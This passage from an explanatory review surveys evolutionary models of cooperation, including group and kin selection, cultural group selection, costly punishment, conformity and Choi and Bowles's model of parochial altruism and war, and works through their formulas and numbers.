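Several assumptions keep the threshold low. Selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. Groups split so rarely that one agent's descendants take over each group before it splits again. The formula also leaves out migration. Traulsen and Nowak's fuller version adds to the threshold the probability that an offspring migrates, divided by q. If that probability equals q, the threshold for 100 groups of 10 rises from 1.1 to 2.1.

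In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same condition from kin selection theory, against Nowak's claim that group selection is a different process. They point out that under these assumptions relatedness within groups is always 1. By the time groups compete, each is all altruists or all non-altruists, so F_ST is also 1. They then built a version in which all adults die each generation and every group splits. For low migration and many groups, they got a condition of the same form, with the average number of migrants per group as the extra term. The result therefore depends on low migration between groups but not on rare splitting. Human groups exchange members much more often than the model assumes.

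### When cooperators compete with each other

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the group that dies out can be anywhere in the population. This helps altruism because an altruistic group seldom expands at the expense of its own relatives. If offspring instead stay near their parents and compete for a fixed number of local places, an altruist's help produces extra neighbours who crowd each other out. Biologists call this the cancellation effect. Lehmann and colleagues note that in some models where each generation replaces the last, it removes the whole benefit of living among relatives. In the first section's example, trimming both groups back to 100 similarly turned a gain for altruists into a loss.

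Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that the cancellation effect can happen to groups too. They arrange m groups of n agents in a ring, where neighbouring groups occasionally swap members. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to copy themselves. In the local version, the copy nearly always replaces a neighbouring group. In the global version, it can replace any group, and the groups in between shift along to make room. In the local version, if groups cooperate because their neighbours' ancestors did, a cooperative group mostly replaces other cooperative groups.

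For weak selection and a large number of groups, cooperation has the advantage under these conditions:

Global: b/c > (p/q) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − r_s) / (1 + (n − 1)r_s)

Local: b/c > (p/q) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − r_s) / (1 + (n − 1)r_s − n r_1)

Here p is the probability that the next event is an individual reproducing, q is the probability that it is a group reproducing, r_s is relatedness within a group, and r_1 is relatedness between neighbouring groups. The two thresholds differ only in the last term, n r_1, which raises the local threshold when neighbouring groups are related. As an invented example, suppose that groups have ten members, individuals reproduce ten times as often as groups, r_s is 0.4, and r_1 is 0.2. The threshold is then about 1.2 for global competition and 2.1 for local competition.

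In the full model r_s is somewhat higher when competition is local, which narrows the gap. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the gap never closes if there are more than three groups, though it becomes negligible when migration is either very rare or nearly constant. The result also affects several studies that used F_ST measured in real populations to estimate how large the benefit of altruism would have to be, because this method assumes global competition. Where groups mostly fight their neighbours, the method makes the evolution of altruism look easier than it was.

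Ispolatov and colleagues found that cooperation can survive local competition. Their 1,000 groups, also in a ring, play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, so cooperating helps neighbouring groups but disadvantages both the cooperator and its own group. When a high-scoring group split and sent one half to replace a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared, even without selection within groups. When the half replaced the lower-scoring neighbour, cooperation could survive, even with moderate selection against it within groups.

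The border between a cooperative stretch of the ring and a selfish one shows why. Each group receives 2.5 times its neighbours' average level of cooperation and pays 1 times its own. If groups are either fully cooperative or fully selfish, the scores are:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, away from the border | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Selfish, at the border | 1.25 |
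| Selfish, away from the border | 0 |

Suppose that a group that splits always replaces its lower-scoring neighbour. When the cooperative group at the border splits, its neighbours are a cooperative group scoring 1.5 and a selfish group scoring 1.25, so it replaces the selfish one and the cooperative stretch grows. When the selfish group at the border splits, its neighbours are a cooperative group scoring 0.25 and a selfish group scoring 0, so it replaces the selfish one and nothing changes. If the neighbour is chosen at random instead, either border group can replace the other, and the selfish one splits more often because its score is higher. Cooperation therefore depends on the rule for which neighbour is replaced.

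### Equations for contests between groups

Most of the equations for group selection give each group a rate of reproduction that depends only on its own members. In a contest, success also depends on the opponent. Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, analyse this case for an infinite number of very large groups. If f(x) is how common groups with a share x of cooperators are, it changes over time according to

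∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) π(x) f] + λ f [2W(x) − 1]

The first term moves groups towards defection, at a speed that depends on π(x), the payoff advantage of defectors in such a group. The second term makes groups more common when W(x), their chance of beating a random opponent, is above one half. The number λ is the rate of contests relative to the strength of selection among individuals.

Alexiou and Cooney prove that in a prisoner's dilemma everyone ends up defecting if λ is small enough. They also propose a formula for the level it must exceed for cooperation to last, and their numerical solutions agree with it:

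λ* = θ π(1) / (chance that all-cooperators beat all-defectors − chance that they lose)

π(1) is what a lone defector gains in a group of cooperators, and θ is higher when fewer groups start close to full cooperation. In one of their games, the payoffs are 1.5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, so a lone defector gains 2. Under their main contest rule, a group of cooperators beats a group of defectors 73% of the time. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common at the start, θ is 1 and the threshold is 2/0.46, or about 4.3. If θ is 2, the threshold doubles. In their runs, cooperation vanished at λ = 0.01 and survived at λ = 14.

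The contest rule also affects the threshold. With the fitness values from the Price example, the 80% group beats the 20% group in 80% of contests under Boyd's rule. Under the rule in these runs, which depends on the difference in average payoff, it wins 62%. Making that rule five times as sensitive to payoffs raises its win rate to 92%.

Even very frequent contests did not produce the best groups. In the game above, groups with 75% cooperators have the highest average payoff, 1.56. As λ increased, the population gathered around 50% cooperators, where the average payoff is 1.5, the same as in a group of only cooperators. A likely reason is that cooperators lose share in every group, so groups with 75% cooperators soon decline and only more cooperative groups can replace them. The supply of such groups then depends on groups close to full cooperation, and the population can't keep its average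 payoff above theirs for long.

However, cooperation may be stable within a group once enough members cooperate, perhaps because defecting no longer benefits the defector. Alexiou and Cooney prove that any amount of group competition then leads to full cooperation, provided that some groups start above that threshold.

### Copying the best groups whole

Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, used a genetic algorithm to compare selection of groups with selection of individuals, in order to learn when companies should reward teams and when they should reward employees. Their 64 players form 8 groups of 8, and each player plays 200 rounds of a two-player game with each of the other seven members of its group. A strategy has eleven genes. Eight set the response to each possible sequence of the partner's last three moves, and the other three supply an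 imaginary history for the opening rounds, much as in Axelrod's code.

Under individual selection, the 32 highest-scoring players survive unchanged. Random pairs of them recombine to produce 32 more, with a 5% chance of a mutation in each new strategy. The program then assigns all 64 players to groups at random. Under group selection, the four groups with the highest total scores survive intact. The program breeds four new groups from their members, choosing parents without regard to individual scores. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and Ladley and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs.

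They first compared the rules in three games:

| | Both cooperate | Cooperator and defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 each | 1 and 5 | 2 each |
| Weak chicken | 4 each | 1 and 7 | 0 each |
| Strong chicken | 4 each | 1 and 10 | 0 each |

Group selection produced higher average scores in all three. More surprisingly, it also produced the highest-scoring individuals, even though only the other rule selects for them.

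When players have fixed moves, individual and group selection can favor different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each member of a fully cooperative group earns 7 × 4 = 28 points per round. A single defector earns 35 but reduces its seven partners to 25 each, so the group's total falls from 224 to 210. Individual selection copies the defector, while group selection eliminates its group. In strong chicken, a group earns the highest total, 252, with six cooperators and two defectors. The defectors earn 60 each and the cooperators only 22, so individual selection keeps the defectors and discards the cooperators they depend on. Group selection keeps both.

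These are the percentages of players in the final generation with a gene for cooperating after each sequence of the partner's moves, oldest first:

| Partner's last three moves | Group selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 55.5 | 30.8 |
| DDC | 58.0 | 26.4 |
| DCD | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| DCC | 84.1 | 67.0 |
| CDD | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| CDC | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| CCD | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| CCC | 98.9 | 77.6 |

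Ladley and colleagues describe the group-selected strategies as nice, forgiving and ready to retaliate. The table best supports "nice", since nearly all the strategies cooperate with a steady cooperator. Six of the eight figures for group selection lie between 48% and 58%, about what chance would produce in genes that players rarely use. Ladley and colleagues acknowledge this for DCD and CDD, and it probably applies to forgiveness too. The gap after three defections may exist because individual selection removed cooperative responses rather than because group selection favoured them.

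They then varied each of the four payoffs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 games, and ran both rules 100 times on each game. Group selection had the higher average score in a wider range of games, including those shaped like the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Individual selection scored higher in one region, where a pair does best by making different moves and both players benefit about equally.

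Suppose two players each earn 0.9 when their moves differ and 0.5 when they match. A group of eight does best when four cooperate and four defect, and everyone then earns 5.1 per round. If six cooperate and two defect, the cooperators earn 4.3 and the defectors 5.9. Individual selection therefore increases the rarer type until the two are balanced, which is also best for the group. Group selection fills new groups at random from the winning ones, regardless of these differences in score, so poor mixtures last longer.

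### How fair the comparison is

Besides using a different score, individual selection breaks up every group in every generation, whereas group selection keeps successful groups together. This reshuffling prevents positive assortment, the term *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* uses for altruists meeting each other more often than by chance. Ladley's players can still reciprocate over 200 rounds, but a gene for unconditional altruism would have no chance of spreading under the individual rule, whichever score the program used.

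Two further sets of runs could separate these effects. One would select groups by their total scores and then reshuffle the players. Everyone in a winning group would have the same chance of being copied, so altruists would be at no disadvantage within their group and altruism should still spread, though more slowly. The other would select individuals but leave their offspring in the parents' groups. If those groups had to stay at eight members, the cancellation effect would probably remove much of the benefit.

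The group rule also selects for the average that Ladley and colleagues report. All groups are the same size, so the group with the highest total also has the highest average. They concede that this makes the higher averages perhaps unsurprising. The results for the best individuals and for the region where group selection lost are more informative, because the rule did not guarantee them.

A larger problem for human evolution is that the two kinds of selection never operate in the same run. Under the group rule, a free-rider in a winning group is no more likely to reproduce than the people it exploits, so altruists face no disadvantage within their groups. Unlike Traulsen and Nowak's model, this one can't show whether competition between groups is strong enough to overcome the disadvantage altruists would otherwise face. Ladley and colleagues present their algorithm as a way to find good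 strategies under each reward system and do not claim that people evolve like this. They suggest combining group rewards with individual incentives in future work, which would bring both kinds of selection into one model.

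## Replacing genes with social learning

The genes in these simulations, including the two in Choi and Bowles's model, can also represent habits that people learn from each other, such as sharing meat or joining raids. A habit "reproduces" when somebody copies it, and researchers call selection between groups on such habits cultural group selection. Its supporters expect it to be stronger than genetic group selection because migrants can adopt local customs, so migration doesn't necessarily make groups alike, and because a defeated group's customs can disappear while its members survive. Someone who rejects genetic group selection in humans, as Agner Fog did in 2026, can therefore still accept the cultural kind. In a simulation, these advantages depend on who copies whom and how often.

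### Copying compared with reproduction

The simplest assumption is that people copy those who do well. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, had each agent meet one other agent per period and adopt its behaviour with probability

W_other / (W_other + W_own)

where W is a payoff. Suppose that cooperators in a group earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1. A cooperator who meets a defector switches 56% of the time, and a defector who meets a cooperator switches 44% of the time. If half the group cooperates, one round of copying reduces the cooperators' share to 47.2%. If the same agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, it would fall to 44.4%. With x as the share of cooperators, and W̄ as the group's average payoff, the expected changes are:

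Copying: Δx = x(1 − x)(W_C − W_D) / (W_C + W_D)

Reproduction: Δx = x(1 − x)(W_C − W_D) / W̄

The two formulas differ only in the denominator. The copying formula divides by W_C + W_D, which is roughly twice the average payoff, so a round of copying shifts the population in the same direction as a generation of reproduction but only about half as far.

Culture changes faster than genes because people can copy each other many times in a generation. With one round of copying a year, cooperators would fall from 50% to about 5% of the group in 25 years, but only to 44.4% after one genetic generation. Faster change helps cooperation only if groups compete on a similarly short timescale or something protects cooperators inside their group.

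The formulas leave out where the new strategies end up. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, used genetic reproduction in a model of a similar problem, which allows a comparison at each step:

| | Copying (Boyd and colleagues) | Reproduction (Krasnow and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent's strategy can change | Every period | Only at birth |
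| Source of the new strategy | One other agent, from the same group 99% of the time | A parent from anywhere in the population |
| Chance of passing a strategy on | Depends on the payoffs of the two agents who meet | Proportional to payoff relative to the whole population |
| Where the new strategy ends up | In the copier's own group | In a random group |
| Random change | 1% chance of becoming another type | 5% chance per gene of a small shift |

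The fourth row matters most for group selection. Random placement leaves only chance differences between groups, which are too small for altruism to spread. Under the copying rule, strategies mostly stay where they are, and agents with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, so all four members of a group often end up with the same strategy within a few periods by chance alone. This has little to do with culture as such, because a genetic model whose offspring stayed in their parents' group would also produce differences between groups.

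### Learning from one's own results

A genetic algorithm can roughly model how people copy those who succeed, because such copying resembles selection. But people also learn by trial and error. *Natural Selection and Social Learning in Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), by the sociologist Michael Macy, compares strategies that evolve under a genetic algorithm with artificial neural networks that adjust their own responses through experience. The comparison indicates that selection and trial-and-error learning can follow different dynamics even in the same game.

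Trial-and-error learning and copying can lead to very different outcomes in the same game, as an invented example shows. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Trial-and-error learners repeat their last move after earning 3 or 5 and change it after earning 0 or 1. After mutual defection, both switch to cooperation and keep cooperating. If only one defects, the other switches to defection, both then earn 1, and in the next round both cooperate. If each player instead copies whichever of them earned more, a cooperator who meets a defector switches to defection. Neither then has a cooperator to copy, so both defect forever.

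The learners reach full cooperation without any selection. So if a genetic algorithm reproduces a pattern of human cooperation, that is weak evidence that people arrived at the pattern through something like selection.

### Costly punishment and contests between groups

Boyd and colleagues wanted to explain why people cooperate in one-off encounters with strangers, and why they punish those who don't, even at a loss to themselves. Reciprocity can't explain either behavior, since the strangers won't meet again. Their model has 128 groups and three types of agent. Contributors cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by 0.2, while defectors avoid this loss by not cooperating. Punishers cooperate at the same loss as contributors, then punish every defector in their group. In a group of n, each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2/n and the defector's by 0.8/n. Contributors and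 punishers defect by mistake 2% of the time.

After receiving these payoffs, agents copy each other by the rule above. The groups then pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of a contest under the replacement rule from the previous section, which favours the group with fewer defectors. At the start, one group consists entirely of punishers and the other 127 entirely of defectors. Each run lasts 2,000 periods, and Boyd and colleagues report average cooperation over the second half.

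Punishment has the same basic problem as cooperation, because contributors benefit from it without punishing anyone themselves, but the disadvantage can be much smaller. A contributor earns 0.2 less than an unpunished defector, however many of each there are. A punisher earns less than a contributor only when there is someone to punish. In a large group, the difference is 0.1 if half the members defect, but only 0.004, or one fiftieth of the contributor's disadvantage, if the only defections are the 2% of mistakes. Defectors earn less than contributors once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group, since 0.8 × 25% = 0.2. In a group of punishers, competition between groups therefore has to overcome a disadvantage of only 0.004.

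Boyd and colleagues tried groups of up to 256 agents. Without punishment, contests maintained a high level of cooperation only in quite small groups, and with punishment they maintained it in much larger ones. *Model 11*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in code, gives these levels of cooperation from single runs:

| Group size | Change from the standard values | Average cooperation |
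|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 84% |
| 32 | None | 70% |
| 32 | No punishment | 10% |
| 32 | No contests between groups | 16% |
| 32 | 5% of copying between groups instead of 1% | 42% |

Mutation accounts for most of the 10% cooperation that remains without punishment. Each period it turns 1% of defectors into contributors or punishers, and when this gain balances the loss from copying, cooperation is about 9%, even without contests. So at this group size, contests alone added almost no cooperation, and punishment added little more.

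*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) writes a version of the model as equations for very large groups. With Boyd's contest rule, the results resemble those of the simulation. Cooney also tried contests that depend on the groups' average payoffs. In those, as punishment got stronger, the long-run average payoff could fall before it rose. Punishment lowers the payoffs of both punisher and punished, so it plausibly weakens a group in such a contest. Under Boyd's rule, the outcome depends only on how many defectors each group has, so even large losses from punishment don't make a group any worse at war.

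Another result from the original simulations supports the explanation based on the falling cost of punishment. Cooney reports that punishment was harder to sustain when punishers bore a fixed cost whether or not anyone defected, as they might if they had to keep watch all the time. A fixed cost removes most of the advantage that punishment has over ordinary altruism.

### Punishment that pays for itself

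In Boyd's model, a punished defector changes its behaviour only if it happens to copy someone else or mutate, not in response to the punishment. Krasnow and colleagues replaced this assumption and got both punishment and cooperation without competition between groups.

Each agent has two genes, one for the probability of cooperating and one for the probability of punishing any given free-rider. Both start near 10%. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives every member of the group, including itself, a benefit of between 0.2 and 1, depending on the run. An agent that punishes loses 1 and the free-rider loses 0.9, so an agent can't get ahead just by hurting others more than itself. Agents remember who has punished them and always cooperate when one of those agents is in their group. Otherwise they cooperate with the probability set by their gene.

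Because of this memory, punishing a free-rider can benefit the punisher in the long run. Suppose that the benefit is 0.8 and two agents can expect to meet 50 more times. Punishing once would reduce the punisher's payoff by 1, but could bring it up to 40 in contributions that the free-rider would not otherwise have made. Other members gain as well, including those who never punish.

With those values and groups of five, agents in one typical run evolved to punish about 20% of the free-riders they met. They cooperated about 90% of the time even when no past punisher was present. In groups of 20, they punished only about 10% of free-riders, yet at least 90% of agents cooperated. Low rates are enough because punishments add up across the group. A free-rider facing 19 others who each punish 10% of the time receives 1.9 punishments on average, which lower its payoff by about 1.7. Free-riding raises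 its payoff by only 0.2, the difference between the cost of cooperating and its own share of the benefit.

Krasnow and colleagues then repeated every simulation with agents who couldn't remember their punishers. The average probability of punishing fell from 7.9% to 1.4%, and cooperation in the typical run dropped to 2–3%. This is strong evidence that punishment persists in their model because free-riders change their behaviour in response to it. The result also agrees with Boyd's finding that, without group contests, punishment largely fails if nobody responds to it.

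Two modelling choices make this result easier to get. First, the response to punishment can't evolve, so no mutant can ignore a punisher and test whether the threat is real. Second, every member receives the full benefit of a contribution, so the total benefit grows with group size. At a benefit of 0.8, an agent in a group of 20 who gives up 1 unit produces 16 units for the group and gets 0.8 back. The size of the benefit accounted for about 80% of the variation in how willing agents were to cooperate without being forced.

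The two models also differ in how often the same agents meet. Krasnow and colleagues gave agents between 16 and 100 expected future meetings with each other, which suits a band of hunter-gatherers. Boyd and colleagues assumed one-off encounters. A person who punishes a stranger and never sees them again gets no later benefit from it, so this kind of punishment still needs another explanation.

### Copying the majority or the leader

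Boyd's agents copy success, which favours defectors unless there are enough punishers. Other forms of social learning pay no attention to payoffs. Theorists have often expected conformity, meaning a tendency to copy the majority, to help cooperation by keeping groups uniform inside and different from each other. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, tested this in a public goods game with 50 groups of 20, where each contribution costs 1 and adds 3 to the shared pot. They compared four ways of learning from one's own group:

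- A payoff-based learner compares its payoff with that of a random member and switches if the other seems to be doing better. These comparisons are noisy, so a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 84% of the time.
- A random learner copies any member.
- A conformist looks at three random members and copies the majority.
- A follower copies the group's leader, whom the program picks at random at the start and never changes.

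In each run, agents used payoff-based learning some of the time and one of the other three rules the rest of the time. They also learned from more successful groups, either by contagion, in which an agent copies a single member of the other group, or by replacement, in which the agent's whole group becomes a copy of the other. Molleman and colleagues made replacement one twentieth as likely as contagion so that both would affect the same expected number of agents.

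Conformity hindered cooperation under contagion. If a share x of the group cooperates, the chance that at least two of three sampled members cooperate is 3x² − 2x³. When one member of a group of 20 defectors has learned cooperation from another group, x is 5%. A random learner then picks up cooperation 5% of the time but a conformist only 0.7% of the time, so conformists eliminate cooperation almost every time it arrives.

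Under replacement, a whole group of cooperators arrives at once, so cooperators are already the majority. Conformity then protects that majority, because a lone defector has the same 0.7% chance of winning over a conformist. This protection helped cooperation most when contact between groups was fairly rare. With more contact, defectors arrived faster than conformity could remove them.

But conformity helped only when the simulation started with one group of cooperators, as Boyd and colleagues' did. When Molleman and colleagues started with only defectors and let agents switch strategies spontaneously 1% of the time, conformity impeded cooperation even under replacement, because it kept the first cooperators from ever becoming a majority. Models that start with a cooperative group skip the stage at which conformity does the most harm.

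Following a leader helped cooperation under both contagion and replacement, from either starting state. Once the leader cooperates, followers do too, however rare cooperation was before. Molleman and colleagues admit that the leaders in their model are unrealistic. Real leaders compete for their position and may take a share of what the group produces, which could make them worse for cooperation.

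Random learning alone made cooperation possible in many runs, and conformity and leadership only slightly widened the range of favourable conditions. When nearly all learning within groups was payoff-based, cooperation almost always disappeared, surviving only under strong selection by replacement. The most important condition was that agents often ignored payoffs within their own group but paid attention to them when they looked at other groups. This condition is hard to meet because it is usually easier to see how well neighbours are doing than how well strangers are.

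Evidence on whether people learn cooperation from each other is mixed. *Model 11* cites work from 2014 in which people did not reliably do so. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game, passing on knowledge through written advice or members who stayed on for the next group. Later groups coordinated better in punishing defectors. Punishment in this game worked better when more players joined in, so the students were learning a joint practice, not just an individual habit.

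### Rules for sharing a resource

In some recent models, agents inherit rules for running a group as well as a tendency to cooperate. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) put 500 agents on a grid where they harvest a renewable resource, grow, fight and reproduce. Some harvest as fast as they can, and others take only as much as the resource can sustain. Agents also differ in whom they attack, whom they allow to share their resource, and whether they check how much others take. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found rules of this kind in communities that kept shared pastures and fisheries going for generations. Each agent carries a coloured marker that shows its group. Offspring inherit all these traits, and an agent with a heavier neighbour has a 10% chance per step of copying that neighbour's traits.

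When all agents drew on a single global stock of the resource, it ran out and the population died in every run, after 123 steps on average. When each patch had its own stock, 98% of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps, and agents who restrained their harvest came to dominate.

Zandee and colleagues used the Price equation to separate the two levels of selection. With local stocks, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96% of time intervals during the first half of the run, while selection between individuals favoured it in only 12%. With a global stock, both levels of selection usually worked against restraint. Rival groups could take whatever a restrained group left in the global stock, so restraint gave the group no advantage. Group selection can therefore work against cooperation when the benefits spill over to competing groups, much as it did in the ring of groups that helped their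 neighbours.

With local stocks, the most successful agents shared with their own group, attacked only outsiders and monitored each other's harvest. This makes it plausible that competition between groups can spread such rules, but the agents began in ten clusters with ready-made combinations of rules. Zandee and colleagues note that common property did best when this initial clustering was strong. They also count both offspring and imitators as an agent's descendants, so their measure of selection can't separate the effect of social learning from that of ordinary reproduction.

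### How much human groups differ

Group selection can act more strongly on culture than on genes only if groups differ more in their customs than in their genes. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath tested this in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (2009). They calculated F_ST between neighbouring countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs. The average was about 0.08, compared with about 0.005 for genes. Simple altruism spreads if F_ST exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), so the benefit would have to be more than 12.5 times the cost for a cultural trait and more than 200 times for a genetic one.

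Modern countries are a poor substitute for the societies in which human cooperation evolved. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied four peoples in northern Kenya who herd livestock and raid each other for it. They asked 759 people about 49 social norms. Cultural F_ST between ethnic groups ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so for altruism to spread, its benefit would have to be between 5 and 11 times its cost. For comparison, they cite a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002. Samuel Bowles had estimated much larger genetic differences between groups, but critics regard his estimate as inflated.

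These differences appear between groups much larger than those in most simulations. The Kenyan ethnic groups have between 60,000 and a million members, while Boyd's simulated groups have at most 256. Between clans of the same people, and between territorial sections of the Turkana, F_ST was only 0.002 to 0.058. The Kenyan figures therefore support cultural selection between whole peoples far better than between neighbouring bands or villages.

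Handley and Mathew also asked whether people cooperate more with groups that are culturally closer to their own. They described 16 situations in which one person could help or harm another, and varied the group the second person came from. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that someone would endorse the cooperative choice. This fits cultural group selection, but people might also prefer to deal with those who share their rules, however those rules arose. Distance is also hard to rule out, because its correlation with cultural difference was 0.93. Handley and Mathew argue against it because norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were the least closely tied to distance. One people, the Rendille, did not fit the pattern. They were more willing to help the Samburu, a stronger neighbour on whom they depend, than members of another Rendille clan.

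A high F_ST doesn't show that a custom is altruistic either. The threshold c/b comes from a model in which helping always has a cost. *Why cultural distance can promote* calls this model perhaps the simplest representation of a conflict between individual and group interests. Enforcement changes that cost. Among the Turkana, men may beat and fine a warrior of their age group who shows cowardice in a raid. Once fighting is safer than refusing, selection within the group no longer works against fighting. Competition between groups then only has to favour one stable custom over another. Alexiou and Cooney's equations indicate that even a little competition can do this if some groups already have enough cooperators.

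### How often groups disappear

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic reports from New Guinea, where small societies had fought each other until recently, to study how often groups replace each other. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the region. Usually some members survived, and many of them scattered to other groups, where they or their children could adopt the local customs. Soltis and colleagues calculated that a single custom beneficial to the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group replacement.

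A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that 15% of the groups without a useful custom disappear each generation, that all the groups with it survive, and that surviving groups replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by about 18% per generation, and the custom takes 27 generations, or nearly 700 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. At the highest group extinction rate in New Guinea it would take about 300 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. Real groups would need longer, because war and bad luck also destroy groups that have the custom.

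These rates also help to interpret the length of a period in Boyd's simulation. Each group has a 0.75% chance per period of losing a contest and being replaced. If a period is a year, about 17% of groups would disappear in 25 years, which is well within the range for New Guinea. If a period is a generation, the rate is less than half the lowest rate Soltis and colleagues found. A period of one year fits the evidence on extinction better, but it means that people reconsider every year whether to cooperate at all, and adopt someone else's behaviour about half the time.

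Soltis and colleagues concluded that cultural group selection is possible but too slow to justify treating most of a society's customs as good for the group.

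## A complete model worked through: altruism, hostility and war

In the simulation by Boyd and colleagues, groups fought at a fixed rate regardless of their members' traits. Choi and Bowles made war depend on the agents' genes, so their model bears on both why wars happen and how they affect cooperation. It is probably the most widely known model of its kind, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*. Its rules are few enough that a reader can work through a whole generation by hand.

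### The agents and the standard values

The genes for altruism and parochialism have two alleles each, which gives four types: parochial altruists, tolerant altruists, parochial non-altruists and tolerant non-altruists. Only the parochial altruists fight, because parochial non-altruists won't risk death for their group.

There are 20 groups of 26 agents, or 520 in all. The 26 are members of a single generation. With the other generations included, such a group would have about 78 people, which Choi and Bowles compare to a coalition of three hunter-gatherer bands. These are the standard values:

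| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups | 20 |
| Agents per group (n) | 26 |
| Value of one altruist's contribution (b) | 0.02 |
| Cost of contributing (c) | 0.01 |
| Benefit from each tolerant member of a friendly group (g) | 0.001 |
| Chance that a fighter dies in a war | 14% |
| Multiplier for deaths among the losers | 2.5 |
| Mutation rate | 0.5% |
| Migration rate | 25% |

Every agent starts as a tolerant non-altruist, so altruism and parochialism both have to arise by mutation.

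### A meeting between two groups

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list the steps of a generation in order. First, each group meets another. Take two invented groups:

| | Parochial altruists | Tolerant altruists | Parochial non-altruists | Tolerant non-altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group | 16 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weaker group | 6 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

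The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. That is 7/26 × 17/26, or 18%, so this meeting has an 82% chance of being hostile. If either group has no tolerant members, the meeting is hostile however tolerant the other group is.

A hostile meeting turns into war with probability D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, which here is 10/26, or 0.385. Choi and Bowles chose this rule because evenly matched groups of humans and other primates tend to avoid damaging fights. If war breaks out, the group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + D/2, or 0.69 here. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.

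Whatever the outcome, each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. On average, the stronger group loses 2.2 of its 16 fighters and the weaker group loses 0.8 of its 6. If the stronger group wins, it also kills each remaining member of the weaker group, fighter or not, with probability 2.5 × D, or 0.96. On average, one of the weaker group's 26 members then survives.

At a difference of 0.4 this probability reaches 1. In groups of 26, a victory by a side with at least 11 more fighters is therefore an extermination. The table gives the outcome of a hostile meeting for different leads:

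| Extra fighters on the stronger side | Chance of war | Chance of winning it | Share of remaining losers killed | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 54% | 19% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 19% | 60% | 48% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 38% | 69% | 96% | 26% |
| 15 | 58% | 79% | 100% | 45% |

The last column is the chance that a non-fighter in the weaker group dies. This risk rises much faster than the stronger group's lead in fighters, because a larger lead makes war and victory more likely and increases the share of the losing group that is killed. Going from 5 extra fighters to 10 raises the risk more than fourfold.

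The program then replaces each person killed on either side with the offspring of two parents drawn at random from the winning group. A non-fighter is as likely to be a parent as a surviving fighter. In the example, about 58% of the surviving winners are parochial altruists, but only 52% of the replacements are, since parents of different types often have children who inherit one of the two alleles without the other. Even so, the number of parochial altruists in the two groups combined rises from 22 before the war to about 28 after it.

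A draw leaves about three dead fighters to replace and no winning group to choose parents from. The published steps don't cover this case. If each group replaces its own dead, the total falls from 22 to about 20.

### Payoffs, reproduction and migration

The agents next play the public goods game inside their groups. Write A for the share of altruists in an agent's own group and T for the share of tolerant agents in the group it met. The payoffs are:

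| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | bA − c | bA − c + gnT |
| Non-altruist | bA | bA + gnT |

The term gnT applies only after a peaceful meeting. With the standard values it equals 0.026 × T, so a tolerant agent can gain more from peace than from the whole public good, which is worth at most 0.02.

Suppose the two example groups meet peacefully. In the stronger group, 18 of the 26 members are altruists, so everyone receives 0.014 from the public good. Parochial altruists, who would win the group's wars, net the least at 0.004. Parochial non-altruists net 0.014, tolerant altruists 0.021 and tolerant non-altruists 0.031.

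Each group then produces 26 offspring. An agent's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the group's total payoff. At each locus, a child takes the allele of one parent or the other with equal probability, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have children of all four types equally often. Choi and Bowles wanted no built-in link between the two genes, because it would have made it easier for the two traits to evolve together. Half a percent of offspring, two or three per generation, get a random type instead.

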